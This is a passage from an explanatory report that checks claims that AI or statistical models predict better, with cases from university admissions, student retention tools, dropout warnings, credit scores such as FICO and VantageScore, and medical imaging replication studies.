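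Gaebler and colleagues also compared a model with admissions staff. On a scale from 4 to 20 that covers academic strength, leadership and public service, the applicants chosen by a model that did not use GRE scores averaged 15.5, while those staff had admitted averaged 14.9. This is weak evidence that the model chooses better. The researchers estimated these ratings with models, and the algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimates, so its class would usually score higher on this scale than a class chosen any other way.

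### Personal qualities in essays

Many universities also look for qualities such as leadership and perseverance, which grades and tests don't measure directly. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI can identify such qualities in 150-word essays about an activity or job. Research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 essays for seven qualities, and the team trained language models to reproduce the marks.

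The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the research assistants' marks and 0.62 with the officers'. Where two officers had marked the same essay, the models' scores agreed better with the officers' marks (0.60) than the officers' marks did with each other (0.28). The scores varied little with applicants' race, sex or family background.

The models predicted graduation within six years about as well as the officers' marks did, but neither did it well. The AUC was 0.603 for the model trained on the officers' marks and 0.587 for the marks, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other 306,463 applications, the models' AUCs were 0.56 to 0.58, only a little better than guessing. A model trained directly on graduation reached 0.626, so the essays contain a little more useful information.

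The scores improved predictions beyond what background facts such as race, sex and parents' education could provide. Among the scores from the research assistants' models, the one for helping others was the strongest predictor. A typical student had a 78% chance of graduating, compared with about 79% for an otherwise similar student who scored one standard deviation higher. In a sample this large, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

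*Using AI in admissions ‘more equitable and transparent’* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported that colleges could use AI tools to shape well-rounded and diverse student bodies. But Lira and colleagues didn't use their tool to select any students, and *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* (Chalkbeat, 2023) described it as a long way from use in admissions. *Using AI to Quantify Personal Qualities from College Applications*, a 2025 student project by DiMasi, applied the models to full-length essays. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with human marks, but the project had no data on how the applicants later did.

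The original essays also come from students who applied well before ChatGPT existed. Applicants can now ask a chatbot to add evidence of perseverance, and readers may not notice. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* cites a study in which 70% of the directors of doctors' training programmes couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from human ones. Even the modest 2023 results may no longer hold.

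### GRADE and the admissions committee

GRADE, a system that the University of Texas at Austin used for its computer science PhD, estimated how likely the admissions committee was to admit each applicant. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained it on 1,467 past applications, using grades, test scores, previous universities and the words in recommendation letters, but not publications. Staff fully reviewed only the applications in the middle of the ranking and quickly checked the rest.

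Waters and Miikkulainen's main claim was that GRADE cut reviewing time by at least 74%. The new process needed 362 full reviews for 588 applicants in 2013, compared with 1,125 for 545 applicants in 2011. Some reviewers did another 150 against the chair's instructions. Waters and Miikkulainen left these out when they estimated that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549. The number of reviews fell by more than half even counting the extra ones, but the estimated hours also depend on their estimate that a check took a fifth as long as a full review.

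GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly. The committee rejected 84.4% of applicants, so GRADE got only about 16 more of the 588 decisions right than a rule that rejected everyone. Waters and Miikkulainen noted this themselves and preferred other measures. At a suitable cut-off, for example, GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But reviewers could see GRADE's scores before they decided, so some of the agreement may have come from reviewers following the software.

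None of these figures shows whether GRADE could recognise good PhD students. It was trained on the committee's past decisions, so it would have copied the committee's mistakes. One of its features was based on how often the department had admitted people from each applicant's university. To test whether GRADE predicted success, the department would have had to compare its scores with students' later achievements, such as finishing the PhD or publishing research. That comparison would still have left out the rejected applicants, some of whom probably did well elsewhere.

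Waters and Miikkulainen included applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin in GRADE's inputs, and the model gave them no weight. They concluded that the department admitted people on academic merit. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can give ethnicity no weight and still reproduce a preference through related facts, such as the university an applicant attended.

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard, but announced this only on 1 December, the day after a widely shared tweet criticised the system. In a statement reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the department said it phased GRADE out because such systems could encode bias. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed thought the department should never have used it. Because the department cited a risk of bias rather than a measured failure, the episode doesn't show whether GRADE made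 admissions more or less fair.

Later models also predict admissions committees' decisions. Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, built and tested one with data on 22,258 past applicants, hoping to make screening more consistent. Heidari Fard and Tabrizi (2026), in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Approach for Graduate Admission Prediction*, built another from 13,000 application records that applicants posted on the website GradCafe. This second model could help applicants decide where to apply, but it gives universities no evidence about who will succeed.

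### Course Signals

Universities can also use software to spot enrolled students who may fail or leave. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) cites a 2010 study in which models classified students with more than 80% accuracy. This could mean very little, since in many universities more than 80% of students stay for a second year, so predicting that every student will stay would also be more than 80% accurate.

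Purdue University in Indiana made a stronger claim for its software, Signals, which showed students a red, yellow or green light for each course. The company Ellucian sold it as Course Signals. In September 2013, Purdue Today (2013) announced that Signals had "increased six-year graduation rates by 21.48 percent". This claim about benefit could be false even if the lights were accurate.

Earlier figures from Purdue, in EDUCAUSE Review, seemed to show a similar benefit.

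| Signals courses taken | Students | Still enrolled after one year | Still enrolled after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83% | 69% |
| One | 1,311 | 97% | 87% |
| Two or more | 207 | 98% | 93% |

Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology at another university, offered another explanation in *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013). He pointed out that students who stay longer take more courses and so have more chances to take one that uses Signals.

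An example based on his figures shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 10,000 students start university, and a quarter of all courses, spread at random, use a tool that has no effect. After one semester, 2,000 students leave, having taken four courses each. The other 8,000 stay for the year and take ten each. The chance of having taken no course with the tool is 0.75⁴, or 32%, for a student who leaves and 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, for one who stays.

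| Courses with the tool | Students who left | Students who stayed | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 633 | 450 | 42% |
| One | 844 | 1,502 | 64% |
| Two or more | 523 | 6,048 | 92% |

The tool seems to more than double the share of students who stay, although it has no effect. If the university counted only the first four courses each one took, the share would be 80% in all three groups.

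This example doesn't explain everything in Purdue's data. Caulfield noted in *Course Signals and Analytics* (2012) that students who started in 2009 and took at least one Signals course stayed at a rate only 1.3% higher than those who took none. He later attributed the disappearing gap to wider use of the tool. But in the example, taking one course instead of none multiplies the odds of staying by 2.5 (10/4), however many courses use the tool. The first courses to adopt Signals may also have attracted students who were already more likely to stay.

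Alfred Essa of the publisher McGraw-Hill then built a full simulation. According to e-Literate's *Purdue's Non-Answer on Course Signals*, it fitted the oddities in the data much better than Purdue's explanation did, and Purdue's reply didn't address the main objections. The university could have settled the matter by comparing students who had taken the same number of courses.

EDUCAUSE Review's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013) explains that the problem with counting courses doesn't affect the finding that students in Signals courses got more As and fewer Fs. A smaller effect on retention than first claimed is also possible. But in July 2014 Feldstein complained in *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals* that the US broadcaster NPR had repeated the rise in retention from 83% to 97% as a proven effect.

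### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is better documented. From 2012 to 2023, the state used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, family income and school size, to predict who would finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked its predictions for about 215,000 pupils. They published the study at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025.

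The system's developer had estimated an AUC of 0.86, but in use it was 0.80. The system still separated pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. But the scores understated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils with an 80% chance, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.60, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the White pupils in this group first.

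To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils were nearly identical, so a gap in graduation rates would probably come from the label. Pupils with the label were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the plausible range was −2 to 12 points. The evidence from trials is also weak. In a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but the other measured outcomes didn't change.

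The researchers then built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income, so every pupil in the same environment got the same score. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time. For a model that also used facts about individuals, the figure was 61%. The individual data improved the prediction, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because if extra help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates.

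This conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups. About 390 of every 1,000 pupils flagged by the individual model would not graduate on time, compared with 320 of every 1,000 flagged by the school model. If help instead got one in eight of those pupils to graduate on time, using the individual model would lead to about 49 more on-time graduates per 1,000 pupils flagged, compared with 40 for the school model. The school model also misses struggling pupils in good schools, but it needs much less data and could be used to direct money to whole schools. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

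Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places less segregated by income than Wisconsin, or otherwise very different from it, such as New York City. The state's records also can't show which kind of help works. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin never told schools exactly how to act on the scores or systematically recorded what they did.

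## Credit scoring

Lenders have used statistical models for decades, so an AI model for credit usually has to beat another formula rather than a person's judgment. The established predictor is the credit score, which ranks people by how likely they are to default on a loan. The definition of default varies. Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2026), a study of US mortgages by an actuarial firm, counts a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years, or if the lender eased its terms before that point.

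The credit industry often reports accuracy as a Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. A score with an AUC of 0.75 has a Gini of 0.50, because it puts 75% of the pairs of a defaulter and a reliable payer in the right order and 25% in the wrong order. Guessing gives a Gini of 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a new model raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.78, that is a 4% improvement, but the Gini rises from 0.50 to 0.56, a 12% improvement. A company can therefore make the same gain look three times as large by reporting the percentage improvement in Gini instead of AUC.

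Mortgage lenders also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, the widest gap at any cut-off between the percentage of defaulters and the percentage of reliable payers who score below it. If 60% of eventual defaulters and 20% of reliable payers score below 680, and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the K-S is 40 points. A score that is "5% better" on this measure would have a K-S of 42.

### Hand's case against complex models

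The statistician David Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that newer methods bring much less practical benefit than their test results suggest. His first reason is diminishing returns. Facts about a borrower overlap, so each new fact repeats part of what the earlier ones showed. In a simple case where every fact is equally useful, his algebra reduces to:

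share of variation explained = dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

Here d is the number of facts, τ is each fact's correlation with the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between any two facts. If τ and ρ are both 0.5, the first fact explains 25% of the variation, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. Ten facts explain 45%, and no number of them can explain more than 50%. Hand thought model-building works the same way, with simple models capturing the large patterns and complex ones improving only on what remains.

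"Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress" (Hand, 2006) compared the best published result on each of ten datasets with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that classifies cases using a weighted sum of their measurements. On the diabetes dataset, always guessing the more common answer was wrong 35.0% of the time, linear discriminant analysis 22.1% and the best method 19.8%. The older method therefore made 85% of the best method's improvement over guessing. That was the lowest share among the ten datasets, and on two of them the older method did as well as the best one.

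The remaining gain can still matter. On a dataset for classifying parts of images, the old method achieved 91% of the best method's improvement but made nearly six times as many errors (8.3% against 1.4%). None of the ten datasets concerned credit.

Hand's second reason is that populations change (population drift), and his evidence for this one does come from lending. He used records of 92,258 people who took out two-year personal loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained the old method and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded around the 40,000th customer.

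A bank can't train on complete outcomes until the loans have ended, so it would have to wait two years after the 5,000th loan. By then it would be dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer, and the tree's advantage would have faded. Hand suggested that complex models are more affected by drift because they fit fine details, which are less likely to last than the main patterns.

This example covers one bank and one kind of model. Lenders now often combine hundreds of decision trees, which is much more reliable than using one, and they can train on far more than 2,500 customers. They can also learn from early defaults without waiting for every loan to end, as Hand acknowledged. The example shows that a model's lead can disappear before a lender can use it, but not how often this happens.

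The statistician Jerome Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that methods can be overhyped and still represent important progress. Hand agreed in *Rejoinder* that there had been substantial advances and accepted Friedman's example of software that reads zip codes, but he pointed out that the patterns in that task are probably fairly stable. Borrowers' behaviour changes with prices, marketing and the economy, so credit is a harder test for a complex model than handwriting.

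### What the benchmarks found

Later comparisons on credit data mostly favour complex models. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight real datasets, and according to *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), methods that combine many models, such as random forests and gradient boosting, consistently beat traditional statistical methods. *Deep learning for credit scoring: Do or don't?* (Gunnarsson and colleagues, 2021) found that the boosting method XGBoost did best, and that deep neural networks did no better than shallower ones and took much more computing.

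Newer papers reach similar conclusions. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports that random forests and two kinds of boosting consistently outperformed logistic regression and single decision trees. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) says earlier research found that boosted trees beat both linear models and basic neural networks at ranking borrowers.

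In the medical reviews, by contrast, machine learning had no average lead over regression in fair comparisons. Credit datasets are often much larger than clinical ones, which gives complex models more to learn from. Some of the credit studies may also have used weak baselines, such as a regression without nonlinear terms. I think boosting's lead over regression on credit data is probably real, but the benchmarks are weaker evidence of how large it is in practice.

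One reason is that benchmarks usually split each dataset at random, so they don't test Hand's argument about drift. A test on later loans would also need a two-year gap after the training loans, to allow for the wait to see which loans default.

Small gains can still be worth a lot to a large lender. If a company makes 100,000 loans a year, 4% default, and each default costs $5,000, defaults cost it $20 million a year. A model that avoids 5% of those defaults without reducing approvals would save $1 million a year. Calibration matters too, because a lender that sets interest rates from predicted risks will charge too little if those predictions are too low.

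### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Universities and employers have the same problem. In lending it is so common that guessing the missing outcomes has its own name, reject inference.

Ignoring the missing outcomes can make a model underestimate defaults. Suppose a loan officer reads the bank statements of applicants with the same credit score and approves half of them. Those approved default at a rate of 8%, and the others would have defaulted at 16%. A model trained only on the approved borrowers, without their bank statements, will predict 8% for the whole group. The true rate is 12%, so a lender that used the model to approve everyone would have 50% more defaults than it expected. A test on past borrowers wouldn't reveal the problem, because those borrowers did default at 8%.

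Hand explained that this bias disappears if the model includes everything that predicts default and has the right mathematical form, but he thought it would be bold to claim that a model meets both conditions. A lender could instead approve a random sample of the people it would normally reject. In the example above, lending to 1,000 of them would lead to about 80 more defaults than lending to 1,000 approved applicants, which would cost $400,000 at $5,000 per default. Checking how rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies is cheaper, but it misses those who couldn't borrow anywhere, and the other loans may have had different terms.

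### Upstart's extra approvals

Upstart, an American lending company, uses machine learning on applicants' education and employment history as well as ordinary credit data. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it a "no-action letter" about how a fair-lending law applied to its model. In return, Upstart agreed to compare the model's decisions with those of a traditional one and report the results.

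The CFPB published some of these results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. It reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and that average annual borrowing costs (APRs) on approved loans were 16% lower. A 16% reduction would lower an APR of 25% to 21%. Upstart's model also approved people with FICO scores of 620 to 660 about twice as often.

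Upstart compared its model, on its own applicants, with a hypothetical model that used traditional credit data without machine learning. The CFPB stated that it had not replicated the analysis and was not endorsing the company. Upstart nevertheless announced that "according to the CFPB" its model approved 27% more borrowers than "traditional lending models". It thus attributed its own figures to the regulator and presented one hypothetical model as traditional lending in general.

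Comparison with a weak model can produce both of Upstart's results, more approvals and lower APRs. Future Nexus, a financial technology news site, describes a test in which a limited model set APRs 5.6 percentage points higher than Upstart's model across all applicants. The limited model was worse at telling applicants apart, so its predictions clustered around the average for a risky group. If a lender approves anyone with a predicted default risk below 10% and applicants average 12%, a model that couldn't tell them apart would predict 12% for everyone, and the lender would approve nobody. With a better model, the lender could identify the safer applicants, approve them and charge them less.

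If the company's analysis was sound, the figures are good evidence that Upstart's model separated its applicants better than the limited model did. They don't show how much of the gain came from machine learning, because the two models also used different data. A plain regression with education and employment history might have achieved much of that gain. The figures also don't show that Upstart's model beats the systems other lenders use.

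Approving more people at lower rates isn't evidence of better prediction unless those people repay. Upstart can check this better than most lenders because it lent to people the traditional model would have rejected and could see whether they repaid. But the 2019 figures don't cover loans made after 2021, when pandemic support had ended and interest rates were about to rise. Checking the predictions for those loans would require the default rate Upstart predicted for each quarter's loans, the rate the traditional model would have predicted, and the actual rate. If both models predicted too few defaults, Upstart's accuracy figure would be wrong for those loans, but its model might still have predicted better than the traditional one.

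The arrangement with the regulator ended in June 2022. Manas (2022), in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, reports that Upstart asked to end it because it needed to keep its risk models accurate and because the bureau's priorities were changing. A company that has to change its model quickly is in the situation Hand described. Ending the letter also ended Upstart's obligation to keep giving the regulator comparisons with a traditional model.

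### FICO against VantageScore

The other dispute is between two companies that sell credit scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from US lenders, so their rules largely determine which score lenders use. From the late 1990s they relied on an older version of the FICO score, Classic FICO. In 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The three big credit bureaus own VantageScore. In July 2025 the agency announced that lenders could start using VantageScore 4.0.

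Both companies say their score predicts better. The table lists their main claims.

| Claim | Reported improvement | Source of the figure | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO 10T beats Classic FICO | 18.8% in K-S | FICO, 2025 | A sample resembling 2016–17 mortgages |
| VantageScore 4.0 beats Classic FICO | Up to 49% more defaults predicted | VantageScore | Over 20 million mortgages, 2013–2023 |
| FICO 10T beats VantageScore 4.0 | About 5% to over 8% in K-S | Milliman, paid by FICO, 2026 | 46 million mortgages, 2013–2025 |

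National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back* reports that FICO compared its 18.8% improvement with a 3.4% improvement for VantageScore, which came from an analysis by the Urban Institute, a think tank. The two figures suggest that FICO 10T beats VantageScore by about 15%, but they come from different samples.

On 1 July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released FICO 10T scores for past mortgages, which made a direct comparison on public data possible. *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026) tested both scores on the same loans. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* reports that FICO 10T led VantageScore 4.0 in K-S by about 5% without the pandemic years, over 6% with all years, and over 8% for the most recent loans. FICO 10T still led, but by about half as much as FICO's earlier comparison suggested.

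FICO calls the study independent, which is generous because FICO paid for it, but anyone can now download the data and repeat the test. VantageScore's *Five Fatal Flaws* objects that Milliman's analysis left out the stressed period in which VantageScore does best. This objection largely doesn't apply to the public mortgage data, because the figure of over 6% includes the pandemic years.

The best evidence for FICO 10T comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which would lose money if they picked a poor score. National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* describes internal documents that an industry group obtained through a freedom of information request. They show that both companies recommended approving only FICO 10T, and that their regulator, FHFA, overruled them and approved VantageScore 4.0 as well. FHFA's *VantageScore 4.0 Implementation FAQ* says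 that both scores passed extensive testing. One could still be weaker than the other, and a 2018 law also aimed to increase competition, so the approval of both doesn't show that they predict equally well.

VantageScore's lead over Classic FICO is less certain. The company's claim to catch up to 49% more defaults is for the run-up to the pandemic. According to an opinion article in National Mortgage News, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that VantageScore had averaged three scores per borrower for its own product but used the middle of three, or the lower of two, for Classic FICO. It also found that VantageScore's most dramatic results came only from loans with Classic FICO scores of 720 or less, a restriction that makes FICO's score look weaker.

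The same problem affects the full dataset, to a lesser extent. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally required a Classic FICO score of at least 620, so the data include very few borrowers below that. Range restriction of this kind normally makes the score used for selection look less predictive, although VantageScore replied, also in National Mortgage News, that the selection can only help Classic FICO. A lead as small as the Urban Institute's 3.4% could come partly or wholly from range restriction. Comparing FICO 10T with VantageScore is fairer, since neither score decided who got a mortgage. If FICO 10T resembles Classic FICO more closely than VantageScore does, the missing borrowers may even make FICO 10T's lead look too small.

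The choice of score greatly affects individual borrowers. In 46 million mortgages, Milliman found a correlation of 0.85 between FICO 10T and VantageScore, and 48% of the loans would have fallen into a different price band depending on which score the lender used. Among borrowers with similar FICO 10T scores, those with higher VantageScores defaulted less, and the reverse was also true. A model that used both scores would therefore probably predict better than either alone.

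Letting lenders choose between scores for each loan doesn't achieve this. A lender can submit whichever score gets the borrower a better price, so the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy will include more borrowers whom the chosen score overrates. VantageScore argued against Milliman that each score would have its own price grid. But *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that by late September Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had unified their pricing for VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO. Separate grids could correct for one score being higher on average, but not for lenders picking the more favorable score for each borrower.

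After the July study, VantageScore shifted its argument from accuracy to coverage. VantageScore's *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026) estimates that the company's score covers about 33 million adults whom FICO's scores don't, nearly 5 million of them creditworthy enough for a mortgage. The company correctly complains that Milliman's study leaves these people out, but the mortgage data can't show how they would repay, because almost none of them got these mortgages. FICO 10T could predict better for people whom both scores cover, while VantageScore brings in good borrowers whom FICO misses. In May, VantageScore had already announced that its score "outperforms" FICO 10T, relying largely on coverage and lenders' opinions.

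A lead for either FICO or VantageScore is weak evidence for or against AI, because the companies' statements don't make clear how much of either score comes from machine learning. FICO says it uses all types of modelling techniques and doesn't advertise which, because what matters is how well the score separates borrowers. It also says both scores can draw on the same data, including rent payments and how balances change over time. VantageScore credits "new technology and more data".

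Lenders are already using VantageScore 4.0 while the argument over it continues. In September, the FHFA ended a limited rollout and opened the score to all lenders that sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore 4.0 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). Some of those may have included a FICO score too. In late September, FICO 10T was still awaiting adoption at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Sinnock reports. If default is measured over two years, the first full year of mortgages made since VantageScore opened to all lenders won't have complete results until the second half of 2029.

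## How often the claims survive checking

FICO, VantageScore and Epic sell products important enough for outsiders to test. Most announcements that AI predicts better get far less scrutiny, so the well-known cases can't show how often such claims hold up. Finding out directly would mean taking a random sample of AI press releases, waiting a few years and checking each claim on new people. The widely cited counts instead start from published papers, and each measures something narrower than whether an announcement turned out to be true.

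Some reviews compare a model's score in internal validation with its score on people from elsewhere. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, did this for 86 algorithms that read medical images. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed models that forecast a sudden loss of kidney function in intensive care. These results are a reasonable guide to how the figure in a press release would change if the model were tested on people from elsewhere.

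The evidence on rankings is less direct. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a new method's lead over its closest rival could be due to chance, but the rivals were other image-analysis methods, not doctors or checklists. The closest available count for benefit comes from a review that judged how many COVID-19 models might be useful in practice.

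Other counts show whether the evidence behind a claim is sound. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running tally of papers with data leakage. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers to reproduce and presented the results in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* at AAAI, a leading AI conference, in 2025. For comparison outside AI, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeats 274 published findings.

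| What the count bears on | Source | Sample | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Yu and colleagues | 86 image-reading algorithms | 44 lost less than 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) or nothing |
| Figure | Shi and colleagues | 12 kidney-injury studies with both AUCs | 3 rose, 1 was about level, 8 fell |
| Ranking | Christodoulou and colleagues | 126 papers on classifying images | In 14%, the chance of a false lead was 5% or less |
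| Ranking | Christodoulou and colleagues | 221 papers on outlining structures in images | In 47%, the chance of a false lead was 5% or less |
| Ranking | Kapoor and Narayanan | 4 civil-war papers that claimed a lead | 0 |
| Ranking | McGreivy and Hakim | 10 fluid-simulation comparisons | 3 |
| Margin (outside AI) | *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | 249 claims with comparable effect sizes | 74 effects were at least as large |
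| Potential benefit | COVID-19 review, cited by White and colleagues | 606 models | 7 |
| Sound evidence | Kapoor and Narayanan | 1,014 papers in 20 reviews | 454 had no reported leakage |
| Reproduction | Gundersen and colleagues | 22 AI papers | 6 fully, 5 partly |
| Replication (outside AI) | *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | 274 claims | 151 |

### Leakage across fields

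Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers affected by leakage across 17 fields in their 2022 preprint, 294 across 17 fields in the 2023 journal version, and 648 across 30 fields in the table they updated in May 2024. The totals vary partly because researchers can disagree about what counts as leakage. From the same radiology review of 62 papers, they counted all 62 in the preprint but 16 in the latest table.

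The 648 flawed papers come from 41 reviews, but these totals don't give a rate because 21 of the reviews list flawed papers without giving the number checked. The other 20 checked 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. One review of research on law accounts for 156 of the 560, and the rate without it is 48%. Across the 20 reviews, the share of flawed papers ranges from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in small reviews of satellite imaging and family relations.

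A failure rate of about half is therefore a fair summary of the fields that researchers have reviewed. The rate is probably lower elsewhere, since researchers are more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem. It also doesn't mean that half the conclusions are wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a reproducibility failure as evidence that falls short of the accepted standard, or as a claim that holds in fewer circumstances than its researchers said, and some leakage may raise an AUC by very little.

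### Scores on people from elsewhere

If a model's internal score were accurate and the new patients were just as easy to predict, chance would lower the score on new patients about half the time. Yu and colleagues found that it fell for 70 of 86 algorithms (81%), by at least 0.05 for 42 of them and by at least 0.10 for 21. They found no study features associated with larger falls, so a buyer would struggle to tell from a paper which score will drop. An earlier review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reports an average fall of 6% across 77 studies that tested models both internally and on new patients. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and the fall was 10% or less in 60 studies.

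For kidney injury, Shi and colleagues report that AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 between internal and external testing. Individual results varied more widely, with falls of 0.01 to 0.13 among the 12 studies that gave both AUCs. One model scored 0.80 internally, 0.76 on one outside group and 0.68 on another. A company that tested it on only one of those outside groups could have reached quite different conclusions about whether the internal figure held up, depending on which group it used.

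A rise in AUC isn't always reassuring either. One of the three models that improved went from 0.81 to 0.95, a larger change than any of the falls, which suggests that the second group was easier to predict or that something went wrong. Another went from 0.940 to 0.951, but its listed sensitivity and specificity were both 1.000. Those would imply an AUC of essentially 1, so the numbers can't all describe the same patients.

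Models built on some kinds of data seem to keep their accuracy in external tests better than others. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* compares internal and external results for models that detect the disease. Most of those based on brain scans or brain waves kept nearly all their accuracy. A model based on speech fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78 on other groups of speakers, and one based on handwriting and movement fell from about 82% accuracy to between 38% and 65% on languages it hadn't trained on. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, all three external tests gave results about as good as the internal ones or better.

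Average results can also look steady while results at individual hospitals vary widely. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. The average AUC was nearly the same in internal tests (0.86) and external ones (0.84). But the true sensitivity in a new, similar study would probably fall between 57% and 89% for internal tests, and between 34% and 93% for external ones. A hospital that relied on the average could therefore end up with a model that misses two thirds of the patients whose tumours have been eliminated.

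AUC can hide a failure at the cut-off that staff use. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a median AUC drop of only about 0.03, across just six studies. One of the six tested software that finds neck fractures on scans. In a group of older trauma patients, the software's sensitivity stayed about the same (86%, up from 85%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so its false-alarm rate was five times as high.

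### Leads that chance could explain

Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference that accepts about 30% of submissions. Of these, 126 were about classification, such as deciding whether an image shows cancer, and 221 were about segmentation, such as tracing the outline of a tumour. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

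In classification papers, the median lead was 0.01 (one percentage point of accuracy) and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical new method got about five more images right than its rival. How convincing that is depends on how often the two methods disagree. Suppose they give different answers on 45 images, and the new method is right on 25 of them and the old one on 20. If neither method were favoured in advance, the probability that the new one isn't really better would be about 23%. With eight times as many images and the same rates, the new method would be right on 200 of the disagreements and the old one on 160, and that probability would fall to about 2%.

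Christodoulou and colleagues did this kind of calculation for papers that reported the most common measures. They didn't have the papers' raw results, so they used other datasets to estimate how closely methods usually agree. Their conclusions held when they varied that estimate. The probability of a false lead was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and above 30% in 58%. For segmentation papers, the shares were 53% and 25%.

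The 86% is the share of classification papers with more than a 5% chance of a false lead, not the share of claims that are false. A paper with a 10% chance of a false lead is included, yet its claim is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. The published shares still limit how many claims could be false. The probability of a false lead is between 30% and 50% in 58% of the papers, between 5% and 30% in another 28%, and between 0% and 5% in the remaining 14%. It doesn't exceed 50% because a method that came out ahead is at least as likely as not to be better.

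- Lowest average: 0.58 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0 = 0.19
- Highest average: 0.58 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.30 + 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.38

Chance alone probably accounts for 19% to 38% of the claimed leads in classification and 9% to 23% in segmentation. The share is lower in segmentation, despite its smaller test sets, because every pixel in an image provides some information about accuracy.

Forecasts about people are closer to classification, since each patient or borrower yields one outcome. But chance is much less likely to mislead a lender with a million past loans than a laboratory with 500 images. The calculation also accepts each paper's scores as reported, so leakage or repeated use of the test set would add more false leads.

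### Rerunning and repeating studies

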